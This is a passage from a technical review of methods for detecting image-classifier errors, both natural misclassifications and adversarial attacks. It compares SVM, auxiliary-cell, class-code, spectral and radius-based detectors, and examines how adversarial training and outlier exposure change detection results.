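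A single weight on confidence fails because of this same conflict, and extra features reduce the conflict only if they are strong enough to outweigh confidence. A curved boundary, like Introspection-Net's, could avoid the problem, but Gorbett and Blanchard preferred a flat one because linear SVMs generalised better than other kinds in their tests. They propose a separate model for PGD instead, which would leave an operator with two specialised detectors.

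### When an attack is missing from training

In the same leave-one-out test, the AUROC for FGSM errors fell from 0.999 to 0.822 when the SVM hadn't trained on them. It fell less for the other sets, from 0.998 to 0.952 for corrupted images and from 1.0 to 0.987 for house numbers.

Detection of FGSM errors probably suffered most because they have their own distinguishing feature in the hidden layer. In the toy example, a detector trained only on natural errors would put all its weight on doubt and none on the hidden feature, so it would miss the FGSM error completely. Real FGSM errors also tend to have lower confidence than correct predictions, and a detector trained on other errors can still use that. Without FGSM errors in its training data, the SVM detected them with an AUROC of 0.822, about the same as the simplest baseline, softmax confidence, which reached 0.830 without any training.

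Hidden activations help detect errors that the network makes with very high confidence. Gorbett and Blanchard selected CIFAR-10 errors with confidence above 99.999%, again excluding PGD. On these errors, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.513, close to chance, and the SVM had 0.922. They report 342 such errors of each type, but that number is hard to believe for natural errors. If 342 of the 475 natural errors were that confident, softmax confidence couldn't have ranked natural errors with an AUROC of 0.930. The result is therefore probably better evidence about the other error types.

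All the attacks in the study targeted only the classifier. Gorbett and Blanchard expect their detector to fail against an attack on the hidden activations it reads.

### Auxiliary cells

The SVM reads one layer and learns from examples of errors. *Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cells for Energy Efficient Detection of Natural Errors* describes a detector that compares two layers and needs no errors for training. Its designers had noticed that the hidden layers tend to be less consistent with one another when the network makes a mistake. They build the detector in four steps:

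1. Choose two layers in the later part of the network.
2. For each class, measure how much each feature map (the output of one filter in the layer) contributes to the network's score for that class, averaged over the training images of the class. A filter that responds to whiskers, for example, would matter for cats and dogs but not for trucks.
3. Keep the feature maps that contribute most, such as the top 64.
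4. Train a small linear classifier on them to answer one question, such as whether the image shows a cat.

The classifiers for all the classes at one layer form an auxiliary cell. The cell predicts the class whose classifier gives the highest probability, and that probability is the cell's confidence.

When a new image arrives, the detector rejects it if the two cells predict different classes. If they agree and both are confident enough, the system outputs that class and skips the rest of the network, which saves energy. If they agree but at least one isn't confident enough, the remaining layers run, and the system accepts the network's final prediction only if it matches the cells' prediction.

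When a pair of cells is confident, the system can therefore use their answer without running the network's later layers, even if the full network would have classified the image differently. Judging by the system's error rate on CIFAR-10, skipping those layers added only about seven errors per 10,000 images on VGG-16, an older and fairly simple type of network.

### A detector with no single threshold

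This detector has no score threshold that an operator can raise or lower, so it has no AUROC. Its designers adjust three settings instead. They count correct predictions as the positive class, so their false negative rate is the false alarm rate.

The choice of layers matters most. Early layers don't yet contain features specific to a class, while the last ones tend to repeat the network's final decision, including its mistakes. Moving the cells deeper lowers both the false alarm rate and the share of errors caught. The designers looked for a pair of layers that kept false alarms at 5% to 10% and still caught 40% to 50% of natural errors. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they chose the seventh and eighth layers.

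The number of feature maps has a similar effect. Raising it from 64 to 128 lowered the false alarm rate from 6.2% to 4.6%, but the share of natural errors caught fell by 5 percentage points.

The confidence threshold hardly affects false alarms. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased the share of natural errors caught from 39% to 43%, because more images went on to the final check, but changed the false alarm rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. Above 0.9, the cells caught fewer errors. An operator who wants a false alarm rate of exactly 5% therefore can't reach it by adjusting this threshold, and would have to change the layers or the feature maps and retrain the cells.

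### The trade-off at a fixed false alarm rate

The same paper tests the cells against a Carlini-Wagner attacker who doesn't know about the detector. It compares them with softmax confidence at the same false alarm rate, so this is one of the clearest measurements of a trade-off between the two kinds of error. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are deeper networks than VGG-16.

| Network and dataset | False alarms | Natural errors caught, cells | Natural errors caught, softmax | Attacks caught, cells | Attacks caught, softmax |
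|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.1% | 44% | 57% | 38% | 29% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 44% | 66% | 45% | 41% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 7.7% | 46% | 51% | 37% | 33% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 11.2% | 51% | 63% | 44% | 43% |

On all four networks, the cells catch more attacks but fewer natural errors. On average, they do 13 percentage points worse on natural errors and 4.5 points better on attacks, so adversarial errors would have to be about three times as common as natural ones before the cells caught more errors overall. This break-even ratio is about 1.4 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 but 12 for ResNet-34. The cells also miss more than half the attacks on every network.

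On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with the cells caught 62% of its natural errors, but it also rejected 27% of its correct predictions. It classified correctly and accepted 41% of images, down from 57% without the detector.

The strongest reason to use the cells is that they reduced the average number of calculations, by 33%, 18%, 12% and 6% on the four networks in the table. Softmax confidence doesn't reduce computation, and a stability test has to run the network at least twice. The reduction might justify worse detection of natural errors on a battery-powered device, but an operator with enough computing power would do better with softmax confidence unless attacks were common.

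The designers also tested an attacker who knew about the cells and made changes of about the same size as before. The detection rate fell from 45% to 9% on ResNet-18, from 37% to 28% on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, and from 43% to 14% on ResNet-34. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 it rose from 38% to 57%. That rise can't be the true effect of the extra knowledge, because an informed attacker could ignore the detector and use the original attack. The informed attack was probably not at its strongest in that test, so the 57% is not good evidence that the detector resists informed attackers.

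### Class codes

The SVM and the auxiliary cells look for patterns that the network happened to learn. Monteiro, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *Constraining Representations Yields Models That Know What They Don’t Know*, impose a pattern instead. They give each class a random string of zeros and ones, its class code, and divide the features of several layers into groups, one for each digit. Training then pushes a group's total activation up if the digit is 1 and down if it is 0. The detector's score is the distance to the nearest code:

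$$s(x) = \min_c \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lvert A_l(x) - C_{c,l} \rvert$$

Here $A_l(x)$ is the activation of group $l$, $C_{c,l}$ is the corresponding digit of the code for class $c$, and $L$ is the length of the code. A prediction is suspect if the activations don't match any code closely.

This should make attacks harder. An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier just by raising one wrong output above the right one. In the CIFAR-10 version, the codes have 48 digits spread over three layers, and two random codes differ in about 24 of them. An attacker who wants a low score therefore has to change about half the groups in the right directions.

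An operator can also add the codes to an existing network. Small trainable modules read its layers and learn to produce the codes without changing the network's weights or predictions. Monteiro and colleagues tested this version on natural errors in ImageNet and in two collections of written requests to digital assistants, HWU64 and CLINC150. The shares of errors caught are measured at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate.

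| Dataset | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, class codes | Errors caught, softmax | Errors caught, class codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWU64 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 81.4% | 83.3% |
| CLINC150 | 0.906 | 0.933 | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.807 | 0.894 | 73.6% | 81.6% |

The ImageNet gain of 0.087 is much larger than the SVM's gains on natural errors, but the baseline may explain part of it. The largest logit had an AUROC of only 0.537 on the same vision transformer, which suggests that its logits were badly scaled. Adjusting the logits first, as in the study of 84 ImageNet classifiers, would have made the comparison fairer. On ImageNet, Monteiro and colleagues also got better results from the last layer alone, with a different measure of distance, so the gain there doesn't come from checking several layers.

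There is less evidence on attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with the codes from the start, images misclassified after a PGD attack matched the codes less closely than clean images did, even though the attacker knew the codes and aimed for a wrong class's code. Monteiro and colleagues plot these distances but don't report a miss rate. They also classified images by their nearest code and tested this classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. When the attacker had full access, the most effective of these attacks cut accuracy from 93% to 2%. When the code modules had been trained on attacked images and the attacker could see only the underlying network, accuracy fell from 91% to 54%.

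Those figures measure how often the codes give the right label under attack, not how often a threshold on the distance would reject a wrong label. The tests on natural errors and on attacks also used different networks. Class codes could work as a shared detector, since they have one score and need no examples of errors, but these results don't show how one threshold would perform on both natural errors and attacks.

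### A spectral detector with unstable training

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, July 2026) presents a detector that treats the activations at five points in a network as signals. The detector summarises each signal by its frequencies, its patterns at several scales and simple statistics such as the variance. A small recurrent network then reads the five summaries in order and estimates the probability of an error.

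The detector is based on the theory that frequency content changes more from layer to layer when the network is about to make a mistake. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for right ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in each group. With 10,000 images, this gap is statistically significant but nearly useless for detection. If the values were normally distributed in each group, the change alone would have an AUROC of about 0.54.

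The detector trains on natural errors first, then on rotated, shifted and noisy images, and then on FGSM and PGD attacks. In the final stage, 50% of the training data is natural, 30% adversarial and 20% shifted. The same weights therefore learn from both natural and adversarial errors, but Arunan J reports results only for natural errors.

Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point had AUROCs of 90.9, 50.0 and 96.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, so the detector learned nothing in one of them. The average was 79.0, with a standard deviation of 25.3. The standard error of that average is about 15 points, so even the gap between it and the softmax baseline of 50.5 could be due to chance.

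The baseline's chance-level score is hard to believe, because softmax confidence usually has an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 for natural errors on CIFAR-10, and Gorbett and Blanchard got 0.930 on the same type of network. Six other standard methods also scored only between 0.327 and 0.557, which further suggests a fault in the network's outputs or in the evaluation. Compared with the usual softmax results, one of the two successful runs is slightly worse and the other is better.

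Removing the frequency features raised the AUROC of the first run from 90.9 to 95.8, which also counts against the theory. Arunan J cautions that the two versions trained for different lengths of time. The detector scored 51.9 on ResNet-18, a smaller network.

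## How the classifier's own training changes the trade-off

A detector's results depend on both its own design and the classifier it monitors. The two kinds of classifier training that matter most here are adversarial training, which makes the classifier more resistant to attacks, and outlier exposure, which trains it to give low-confidence predictions on images unrelated to its classes. Either can change which errors a detector catches, even if the detector itself stays the same.

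### Adversarial training and confidence

Ordinary training lowers the loss $\ell$ on each training image $x$. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss that an attack can find near the image:

$$\min_\Theta \; \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\Theta; x')$$

Here $\Theta$ denotes the network's weights and $\epsilon$ is the most any pixel may change. In practice, an attack such as PGD searches for the worst $x'$. Adversarial training penalizes high confidence near a class border, because a small change could make the network confidently wrong. Networks trained this way therefore tend to be less confident in both their right and wrong predictions.

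*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski et al., 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures, using softmax confidence as the detector. On clean CIFAR images, confidence detected errors about equally well in both groups. Under PGD attacks, it still worked on the adversarially trained networks but failed on the ordinary ones, which were more confident when wrong than when right.

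*Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) had found the same contrast with attacks that searched for the most confident wrong prediction. Rejecting low-confidence predictions stopped some of these attacks on an adversarially trained network but none on an ordinary one. The benefit shrank sharply as the allowed change per pixel approached 0.03.

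The advantage of adversarially trained networks may not extend to other attacks. Grabinski and colleagues also used the Square attack, which makes random changes until the label flips and doesn't use gradients. Confidence detected the resulting errors about as well on ordinary networks as on adversarially trained ones, which suggests that the adversarially trained networks had overfitted to the attacks used in their training. The pairs also weren't perfectly matched, since some of the adversarially trained networks had learned from extra data that their ordinary counterparts hadn't seen.

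*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), which introduced CCAT, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on attacked images. Its detection test compares attacked images with correctly classified clean ones, so the AUROC excludes natural errors.

### Opposite effects on two scores

Bahat and colleagues tested several detectors of natural errors on pairs of networks, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. Mandelbaum and Weinshall had trained these networks for *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017), using both clean and FGSM images for the adversarial training. The table shows how each AUROC changed from the ordinary network to the adversarially trained one.

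| Detector | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.806 → 0.813 | 0.834 → 0.842 |
| KL divergence score | 0.814 → 0.801 | 0.835 → 0.825 |
| Distance score | 0.786 → 0.866 | 0.782 → 0.858 |
| Learned detector | 0.846 → 0.868 | 0.864 → 0.869 |

The distance score is Mandelbaum and Weinshall's own. It finds the $k$ training images whose hidden activations $f$ are closest to those of the new image, and measures how strongly they support the predicted class $\hat y$:

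$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j=\hat y} e^{-\lVert f(x)-f(x_j)\rVert}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\lVert f(x)-f(x_j)\rVert}}$$

Mandelbaum and Weinshall's confidence score weights each of an image's nearest training images by e^(−distance), measured in the network's embedding, and takes the predicted class's share of the total weight. A low score makes the prediction suspect. Suppose the network predicts "cat" and the nearest training images are two cats at distance 1 and a dog at distance 2. The score is 0.84. If training had pushed the dog out to distance 3, the score would be 0.94. Mandelbaum and Weinshall suggest that adversarial training helps by moving neighbouring images of different classes further apart.

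The KL score may perform worse because adversarial training makes outputs more stable in general, including wrong ones. This is a guess, since mirroring an image changes it very differently than an attack does.

The two networks in each pair may differ in accuracy, which would affect these figures. Comparing detectors within a column is more informative because they all score the same predictions. Relative to softmax confidence, the distance score gained about 0.07 on both datasets and the KL score lost about 0.02. A change in the number of errors can't easily explain these opposite shifts. An operator who switches to an adversarially trained classifier should therefore choose the detector again.

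### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\ln F_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[D_{KL}(U\,\|\,F(\tilde x))\big]$$

The first term covers ordinary training images. The second covers unrelated images $\tilde x$, for which the ideal output $U$ gives every class the same probability (0.1 each if there are ten classes). The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) introduced the method for detecting unfamiliar images and chose $\lambda$ so that accuracy hardly changed. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that accuracy often falls anyway.

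*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) trained three types of network with and without outlier exposure and used softmax confidence to detect natural errors. The miss rates are for a 5% false alarm rate.

| Network | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, miss rate | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 0.901 → 0.900 | 43% → 47% | 0.849 → 0.838 | 66% → 71% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.931 → 0.931 | 30% → 39% | 0.885 → 0.864 | 57% → 63% |
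| DenseNet | 0.931 → 0.914 | 39% → 46% | 0.862 → 0.843 | 63% → 70% |

Outlier exposure made natural errors harder to detect in every case. On the wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, the AUROC barely changed, but the miss rate at a usable threshold rose by almost nine percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues found that the training lowered confidence in correct predictions, bringing it closer to the confidence in errors. It also packed the hidden activations of each class more tightly. Tighter packing helps the detector recognize unfamiliar images, which lie far from every class, and the AUROC for detecting them rose from 0.923 to 0.986 on the wide ResNet. But it makes natural errors harder to separate from correctly classified images, because the two lie much closer together.

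Training a classifier with outlier exposure may also leave more natural errors to catch when images differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way generalised worse to shifted images than one trained normally.

Gorbett and Blanchard also report results for attacks. Their comparison is less controlled because they downloaded networks that different groups had trained. The arrows again go from the network trained without outlier exposure to the one trained with it.

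| Type of error | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, SVM | Tiny ImageNet, softmax | Tiny ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.930 → 0.927 | 0.939 → 0.935 | 0.860 → 0.846 | 0.847 → 0.820 |
| FGSM | 0.830 → 0.998 | 0.980 → 1.000 | 0.998 → 0.720 | 0.999 → 0.984 |
| Carlini-Wagner, total change | 0.982 → 0.752 | 0.991 → 0.891 | 0.908 → 0.823 | 0.967 → 0.994 |
| Carlini-Wagner, largest change | 0.916 → 0.817 | 1.000 → 0.910 | 0.855 → 0.815 | 0.887 → 0.995 |
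| Pooled errors | 0.925 → 0.871 | 0.969 → 0.973 | 0.886 → 0.828 | 0.931 → 0.957 |

When softmax confidence was the detection score, detection of both Carlini-Wagner attacks got worse on both datasets. These attacks used a confidence setting of zero, so the errors they cause on an ordinary network have low confidence and stand out from its correct predictions. Lowering the confidence of correct predictions would make these errors stand out less. The FGSM results are harder to explain, since AUROC rose on one dataset and fell on the other.

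The pooled SVM results with outlier exposure are the paper's headline figures. On Tiny ImageNet, outlier exposure raised the pooled score by 0.026 but lowered the AUROC for natural errors by 0.027, to 0.820. That is the lowest of the four Tiny ImageNet results in that row, and 0.040 below plain softmax confidence on the ordinary network. Someone who chose the network by its pooled score would pick the one whose natural errors the SVM detects worst.

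### Fewer errors, harder errors or a better signal

Changing the network also changes which predictions are wrong, so each network's detector has a different set of errors to find. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that AUROCs for error detection therefore can't be compared directly between networks. Comparisons of attack detection can have the same problem, because attacks generally produce different images for different networks.

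An AUROC can change because the network makes fewer errors, because the remaining errors are harder to detect, or because the signal has improved. Suppose a network makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 images. Half of the errors are easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.95 against correct predictions, and half are hard, with an AUROC of 0.75. The table shows the effects of different changes. It uses the equal-spread normal distributions from the earlier worked example and keeps the scores of correct predictions fixed.

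| Change to the network | Easy errors | Hard errors | AUROC | Errors accepted at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 0.85 | 500 |
| Fewer errors, same mix | 300 | 300 | 0.85 | 300 |
| Fewer errors, mostly hard ones left | 100 | 500 | 0.78 | 400 |
| Better signal (AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.83) | 500 | 500 | 0.90 | 390 |
| 1,000 extra easy errors | 1,500 | 500 | 0.90 | 750 |

The last two networks have the same AUROC, but one lets through almost twice as many errors as the other. The network with the lowest AUROC is better for an operator than the original.

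*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) disputes the idea that AUROC favours inaccurate networks. Across 523 ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the network with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate. This is good evidence against a general bias, but it doesn't rule out an effect between a particular pair of networks, because the classifiers differed in many other ways that could have cancelled it out.

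Training the classifier with OpenMix, which Zhu and colleagues propose in place of outlier exposure, can improve detection substantially. OpenMix adds an "outlier" class and blends each unrelated image with a training image. A blend that is 70% cat gets a label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 outlier. The detector is still softmax confidence, computed over the original classes. On the wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, OpenMix raised the AUROC from 0.931 to 0.948, cut the miss rate from 30% to 22%, and raised accuracy from 95.91% to 97.16%.

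On 10,000 images, the ordinary network would make 409 errors, and the detector would accept about 123 of them. With OpenMix, the network would make 284 errors, and the detector would accept about 63. If the detector had still missed 30% of errors, it would have accepted 86, so about three fifths of the improvement comes from the more accurate classifier. The rest could come from a better signal or from easier remaining errors. Comparing the two networks on images that both misclassify would help separate these explanations.

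### RAT and the distance to the border

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, train a network specifically so that its natural errors are easier to detect. Their score is the robust radius, the smallest change per pixel that alters the predicted label $\hat y$:

$$r(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty : \hat y(x+\delta) \ne \hat y(x)\}$$

An image is suspect if its radius, the distance to the nearest point where its label changes, is small. Calculating the radius exactly isn't practical for a large network, so Yan and Weng move the image in the FGSM direction and search for the point where the label changes. A faster version divides the gap between the predicted class's logit and each other class's logit by the rate at which that gap closes, and takes the smallest result. If the gaps to two classes are 4 and 6, and they close at rates of 1,000 and 3,000 per unit of pixel change, the distances are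 0.004 and 0.002. The radius is therefore 0.002, even though it comes from the class with the larger gap. The faster version processed 825 images a second, compared with 60 for the search and 952 for softmax confidence.

Ordinary adversarial training increases the radius, but for right and wrong predictions alike. On a ResNet-18, it raised the median from 0.00089 to 0.00334 for correct predictions and from 0.00017 to 0.00049 for errors, while the AUROC went from 0.829 to 0.825. RAT, short for Radius Aware Training, therefore treats the two differently:

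$$L_{\text{RAT}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x',y) & \text{if } \hat y(x) = y \\ \min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x',y) & \text{if } \hat y(x) \ne y \end{cases}$$

Yan and Weng add a second loss to the ordinary one, with $\epsilon = 0.001$. For each training image the network classifies correctly, this loss uses the nearby version with the highest loss, which should push the image away from the decision boundary, while for misclassified images it uses the nearby version with the lowest loss. A misclassified image close to the right class therefore adds little to the loss, so training does less to move it.

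| Network and dataset | Accuracy, ordinary → RAT | AUROC, softmax, ordinary | AUROC, softmax, RAT | AUROC, radius, RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.55% → 97.60% | 0.898 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 96.40% → 95.68% | 0.924 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.44% → 82.14% | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 76.79% → 76.40% | 0.846 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
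| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.20% → 77.29% | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 look real. The wide ResNet's accuracy hardly changed, so fewer errors can't explain its result. The ResNet110 became less accurate, and extra errors that were easy to detect could have raised its AUROC. But its AURC (multiplied by 1,000) fell from 5.09 to 3.60. If the ranking of the images had stayed the same, extra errors could only have raised AURC, so the ranking must have improved.

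Yan and Weng say that their method consistently beats every confidence score they tested, but on ImageNet the radius did worse than softmax confidence on the ordinary network. To catch 95% of errors, it had to reject 53% of correct predictions instead of 46%. (Yan and Weng count errors as the positive class, while Zhu and colleagues do the reverse.)

RAT's special treatment of wrong predictions probably doesn't matter much either. On CIFAR-10, using the wide ResNet with the radius as the score, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.926, adversarial training 0.955 and RAT 0.959. The gap between adversarial training and RAT is smaller than the variation between runs. Even a reversed version of adversarial training, which always uses the most favourable nearby image, reached 0.950. RAT may add little because networks eventually classify nearly all their CIFAR-10 training images correctly, which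 leaves few wrong predictions for it to treat differently.

Yan and Weng didn't test attacked images. Like the detector of Zhao and colleagues that counts attack steps, the radius should catch adversarial errors just past a border but miss those from attacks that continue further. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the median correct prediction on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 was less than one brightness level from a border. PGD attacks often allow changes of 8 levels, enough to cross a border and end up further from it than the median correct prediction. Training with $\epsilon = 0.001$, about a quarter of a level, is unlikely to prevent this. RAT is therefore a specialised method for natural errors unless tests show that it also detects adversarial ones.

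### Few-shot training and "natural adversaries"

An operator may be unable to retrain a whole network. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* starts from a pretrained CLIP network and learns only its prompts, the text inputs that represent the classes, from 1 to 16 images per class. The method takes random crops of each image and treats the crop that best matches the class's prompt as a normal example and the worst match as a stand-in for an error. Training pulls the stand-in towards separate "negative" prompts and away from every class. The detector is again softmax confidence.

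On ImageNet with 16 images per class, the method reached an AUROC of 0.831 and an accuracy of 72.01%, compared with 0.828 and 71.44% for CoOp, a standard way of learning prompts. Excess AURC is AURC minus the value that a perfect ranking would achieve at the same accuracy. The method lowered AURC from 104.0 to 100.6 but excess AURC only from 58.7 to 57.1, so higher accuracy accounts for at least half of the drop in AURC. The true share is probably larger, because excess AURC also tends to fall when there are fewer errors.

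Learning prompts at all made a much bigger difference. With one image per class, CoOp raised the AUROC from 0.697 to 0.816, while accuracy rose by less than two points. AURC fell by 82 points and excess AURC fell by 75, so most of the improvement in AURC came from a better ranking.

The "natural adversary" images include ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. The new method's AUROC on this set was 0.774, and its AURC figures imply an accuracy of about 51%. The study attributes the drop mainly to the pretrained model's vulnerability to adversarial attacks, but nobody attacked these images, and selecting difficult photographs is enough to lower both figures. Results on the study's second set, ImageNet-O, are harder to interpret because Gorbett and Blanchard describe it as a collection of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If so, no prediction on it could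 be right, and an AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions would have no clear meaning.

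## One shared detector or two specialised ones

After choosing a classifier, an operator has to decide whether to attach one detector for both kinds of error or a specialised detector for each. The main reason to share is that the operator doesn't know in advance why a prediction is wrong. A shared detector doesn't need that information, because it rejects whatever scores above its single threshold. The operator also has only one false alarm rate to set and monitor.

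A shared detector can also save computation, but often not much. The classifier already computes softmax confidence with every prediction, so an operator who pairs it with an adversarial detector needs extra computation only for the adversarial detector. Sharing saves more if both specialised detectors need a lot of computation, for example if each has to run the classifier several more times.

A specialised detector can use whatever signal suits its own kind of error, and can treat either high or low values of that signal as suspect. Gorbett and Blanchard's joint SVM failed on PGD errors because it had learned to treat low confidence as suspect, while a detector for PGD alone can treat high confidence as suspect. A shared detector also raises the same alarm for both kinds of error, even though a natural error needs a second opinion, for instance from a doctor, and an attack needs a security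 alert because the attacker may try again.

### Splitting the false alarm budget

Two detectors each raise false alarms, so an operator who will accept a total false-alarm rate of 5% has to divide that 5% between them. Running the detectors in sequence doesn't avoid this, because a correct prediction still has to pass both.

In the earlier worked example, natural errors scored on average 1.4 standard deviations above correct predictions, and adversarial errors scored 2.8 above. Suppose two specialised detectors raise these separations to 1.7 and 3.5. A detector with separation $d$ and threshold $t$ catches a share $\Phi(d - t)$ of the errors it targets.

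| System | Threshold, natural | Threshold, adversarial | Natural errors caught | Adversarial errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared detector, 5% | 1.645 | 1.645 | 40.3% | 87.6% |
| Specialists, 2.5% each | 1.960 | 1.960 | 39.7% | 93.8% |
| Specialists, 4% natural and 1% adversarial | 1.751 | 2.326 | 48.0% | 88.0% |

With an even split, the specialists catch more adversarial errors but slightly fewer natural ones, even though the natural-error specialist separates its errors better than the shared detector does. The specialist's threshold is 0.315 higher, so to catch as many natural errors as the shared detector, it needs a separation of about 1.72, which means raising its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.89.

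An even split is a poor choice here because the adversarial specialist can use a much higher threshold. Giving it only 1% of the 5% budget lets the pair beat the shared detector on both kinds of error. An even split matters less as the total budget gets stricter, with the separation having to rise by 0.25 if the total is 1% and by 0.20 if it is 0.1%.

These figures count only the errors of its own kind that each specialist catches, and this simplification affects the comparison. Suppose the adversarial specialist flags natural errors no more often than it flags correct predictions, and does so independently of the other detector. It would still catch 2.5% of the natural errors that the other detector misses. With the even split, the pair would then catch 41.3% of natural errors, slightly more than the shared detector.

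The figures also assume that the two detectors never raise a false alarm on the same input. If their false alarms overlapped completely, each could run at the full 5% false-alarm rate, and they would catch 52% of natural errors and 97% of adversarial ones.

Published results differ on whether specialising increases separation by 0.315, the gain an even split requires. When Lust and Condurache trained GIT, their gradient detector, on natural errors alone instead of all types, its AUROC for natural errors rose only from 0.873 to 0.877. Under the same normal distributions, separation rose by about 0.03. Gorbett and Blanchard's specialised SVM had an AUROC of 0.939. If joint training lowered it to 0.863, which is one reading of their results, specialising increased separation by about 0.64, twice the required gain.

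### Telling the causes apart

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, argue that a detector should distinguish natural errors from attacks because this would make the problem easier to fix. An operator could retrain the classifier to reduce natural errors, or filter the inputs to block attacks. Their argument is about repairing the system, but responding to a single alarm also depends on knowing the cause.

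The RED detector corrects the softmax confidence. Each training example gets a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the residual is the target minus the confidence. A Gaussian process then learns to predict the residual for a new input from its similarity to the training examples, comparing both the inputs and the softmax outputs. It also gives a variance with each prediction.

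The simplest case has one training example, with residual $r_1$ and similarity $\rho$ to the new input, and no noise:

$$\text{predicted residual} = \rho\, r_1, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \rho^2$$

Suppose the training example was an error made with 0.9 confidence, so its residual is −0.9, and a new prediction also has 0.9 confidence. If the similarity between the two is 0.8, the predicted residual is −0.72, which lowers the score to 0.18, and the variance is 0.36. If the similarity is 0.1, the score stays at 0.81 but the variance is 0.99. A low score suggests a natural error, while a high variance means that the input and output don't resemble the training data, possibly because of an attack.

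RED is a good detector of natural errors. Qiu and Miikkulainen tested it on 125 datasets from the UCI repository, most of them small tables of measurements. They scored it by average precision, which summarises how many alarms are correct across all thresholds. RED was significantly better than softmax confidence on 87 datasets and never significantly worse. On three image networks, it gained between 1.6 and 3.8 percentage points. Introspection-Net, the logit-based detector, did worse than softmax confidence on all three.

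The evidence that RED can identify attacks is much weaker. The variance beat softmax confidence at finding adversarial samples on 122 of the 125 datasets, but the researchers had built those samples to make the classifier wrong with the highest possible confidence, so softmax confidence did no better than chance. The researchers didn't test attacks on images, fix a false alarm rate or try an attacker who knew about the variance. In plots for three of the datasets, natural errors have low scores and adversarial samples have high variance, but the paper doesn't report how often the score and variance together would indicate the right cause.

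An operator who put one threshold on RED's score and another on its variance would have two specialised detectors that share one model. This saves computation, but the operator would still have to divide the allowed false alarms between them.

Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning the Chaos*, also argue for different responses, correcting the classifier for accidental noise and discarding attacked images. Their detector is a vision transformer that sorts images into original, attacked and accidentally noisy. On a set of celebrity faces, with a classifier that predicts gender, the detector correctly identified 99.5% of original images, 99.5% of images attacked with PGD and 91.3% of images with Gaussian noise. On a smaller set of faces, it correctly identified 91.9% of the originals and 84.2% of images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which it hadn't been trained on.

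However, accidental noise is different from natural error. The gender classifier was still right on 97.8% of the images with Gaussian noise, and an error detector should accept those predictions. Jain and colleagues' detector identifies how an image was altered, not whether the classifier misclassified it.

Separate alarms are most useful to someone watching for attacks. In the earlier example, 10,000 inputs included 10 adversarial errors and 500 natural ones, and the shared detector raised nearly 700 alarms. A detector specialised for adversarial errors, with a separation of 3.5 and a 2.5% false alarm rate, would raise about 260 if it flagged natural errors no more often than correct predictions. Both detectors would catch about 9 of the 10 adversarial errors.

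An operator can also pair a shared detector, which decides what to reject, with a second model that sorts only the rejected inputs by likely cause. The second model can't add false alarms, so the operator doesn't have to split the false-alarm budget between two detectors. Gorbett and Blanchard's SVMs separated natural errors from FGSM errors perfectly, which suggests that sorting can work for known attacks. But the second model would also have to handle correct predictions that the shared detector rejected.

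### Layer inconsistency

Adversarial specialists have improved a good deal on the detectors of 2019. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* relies on the assumption that an attack disturbs a few of a network's layers sharply and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. It combines two tests:

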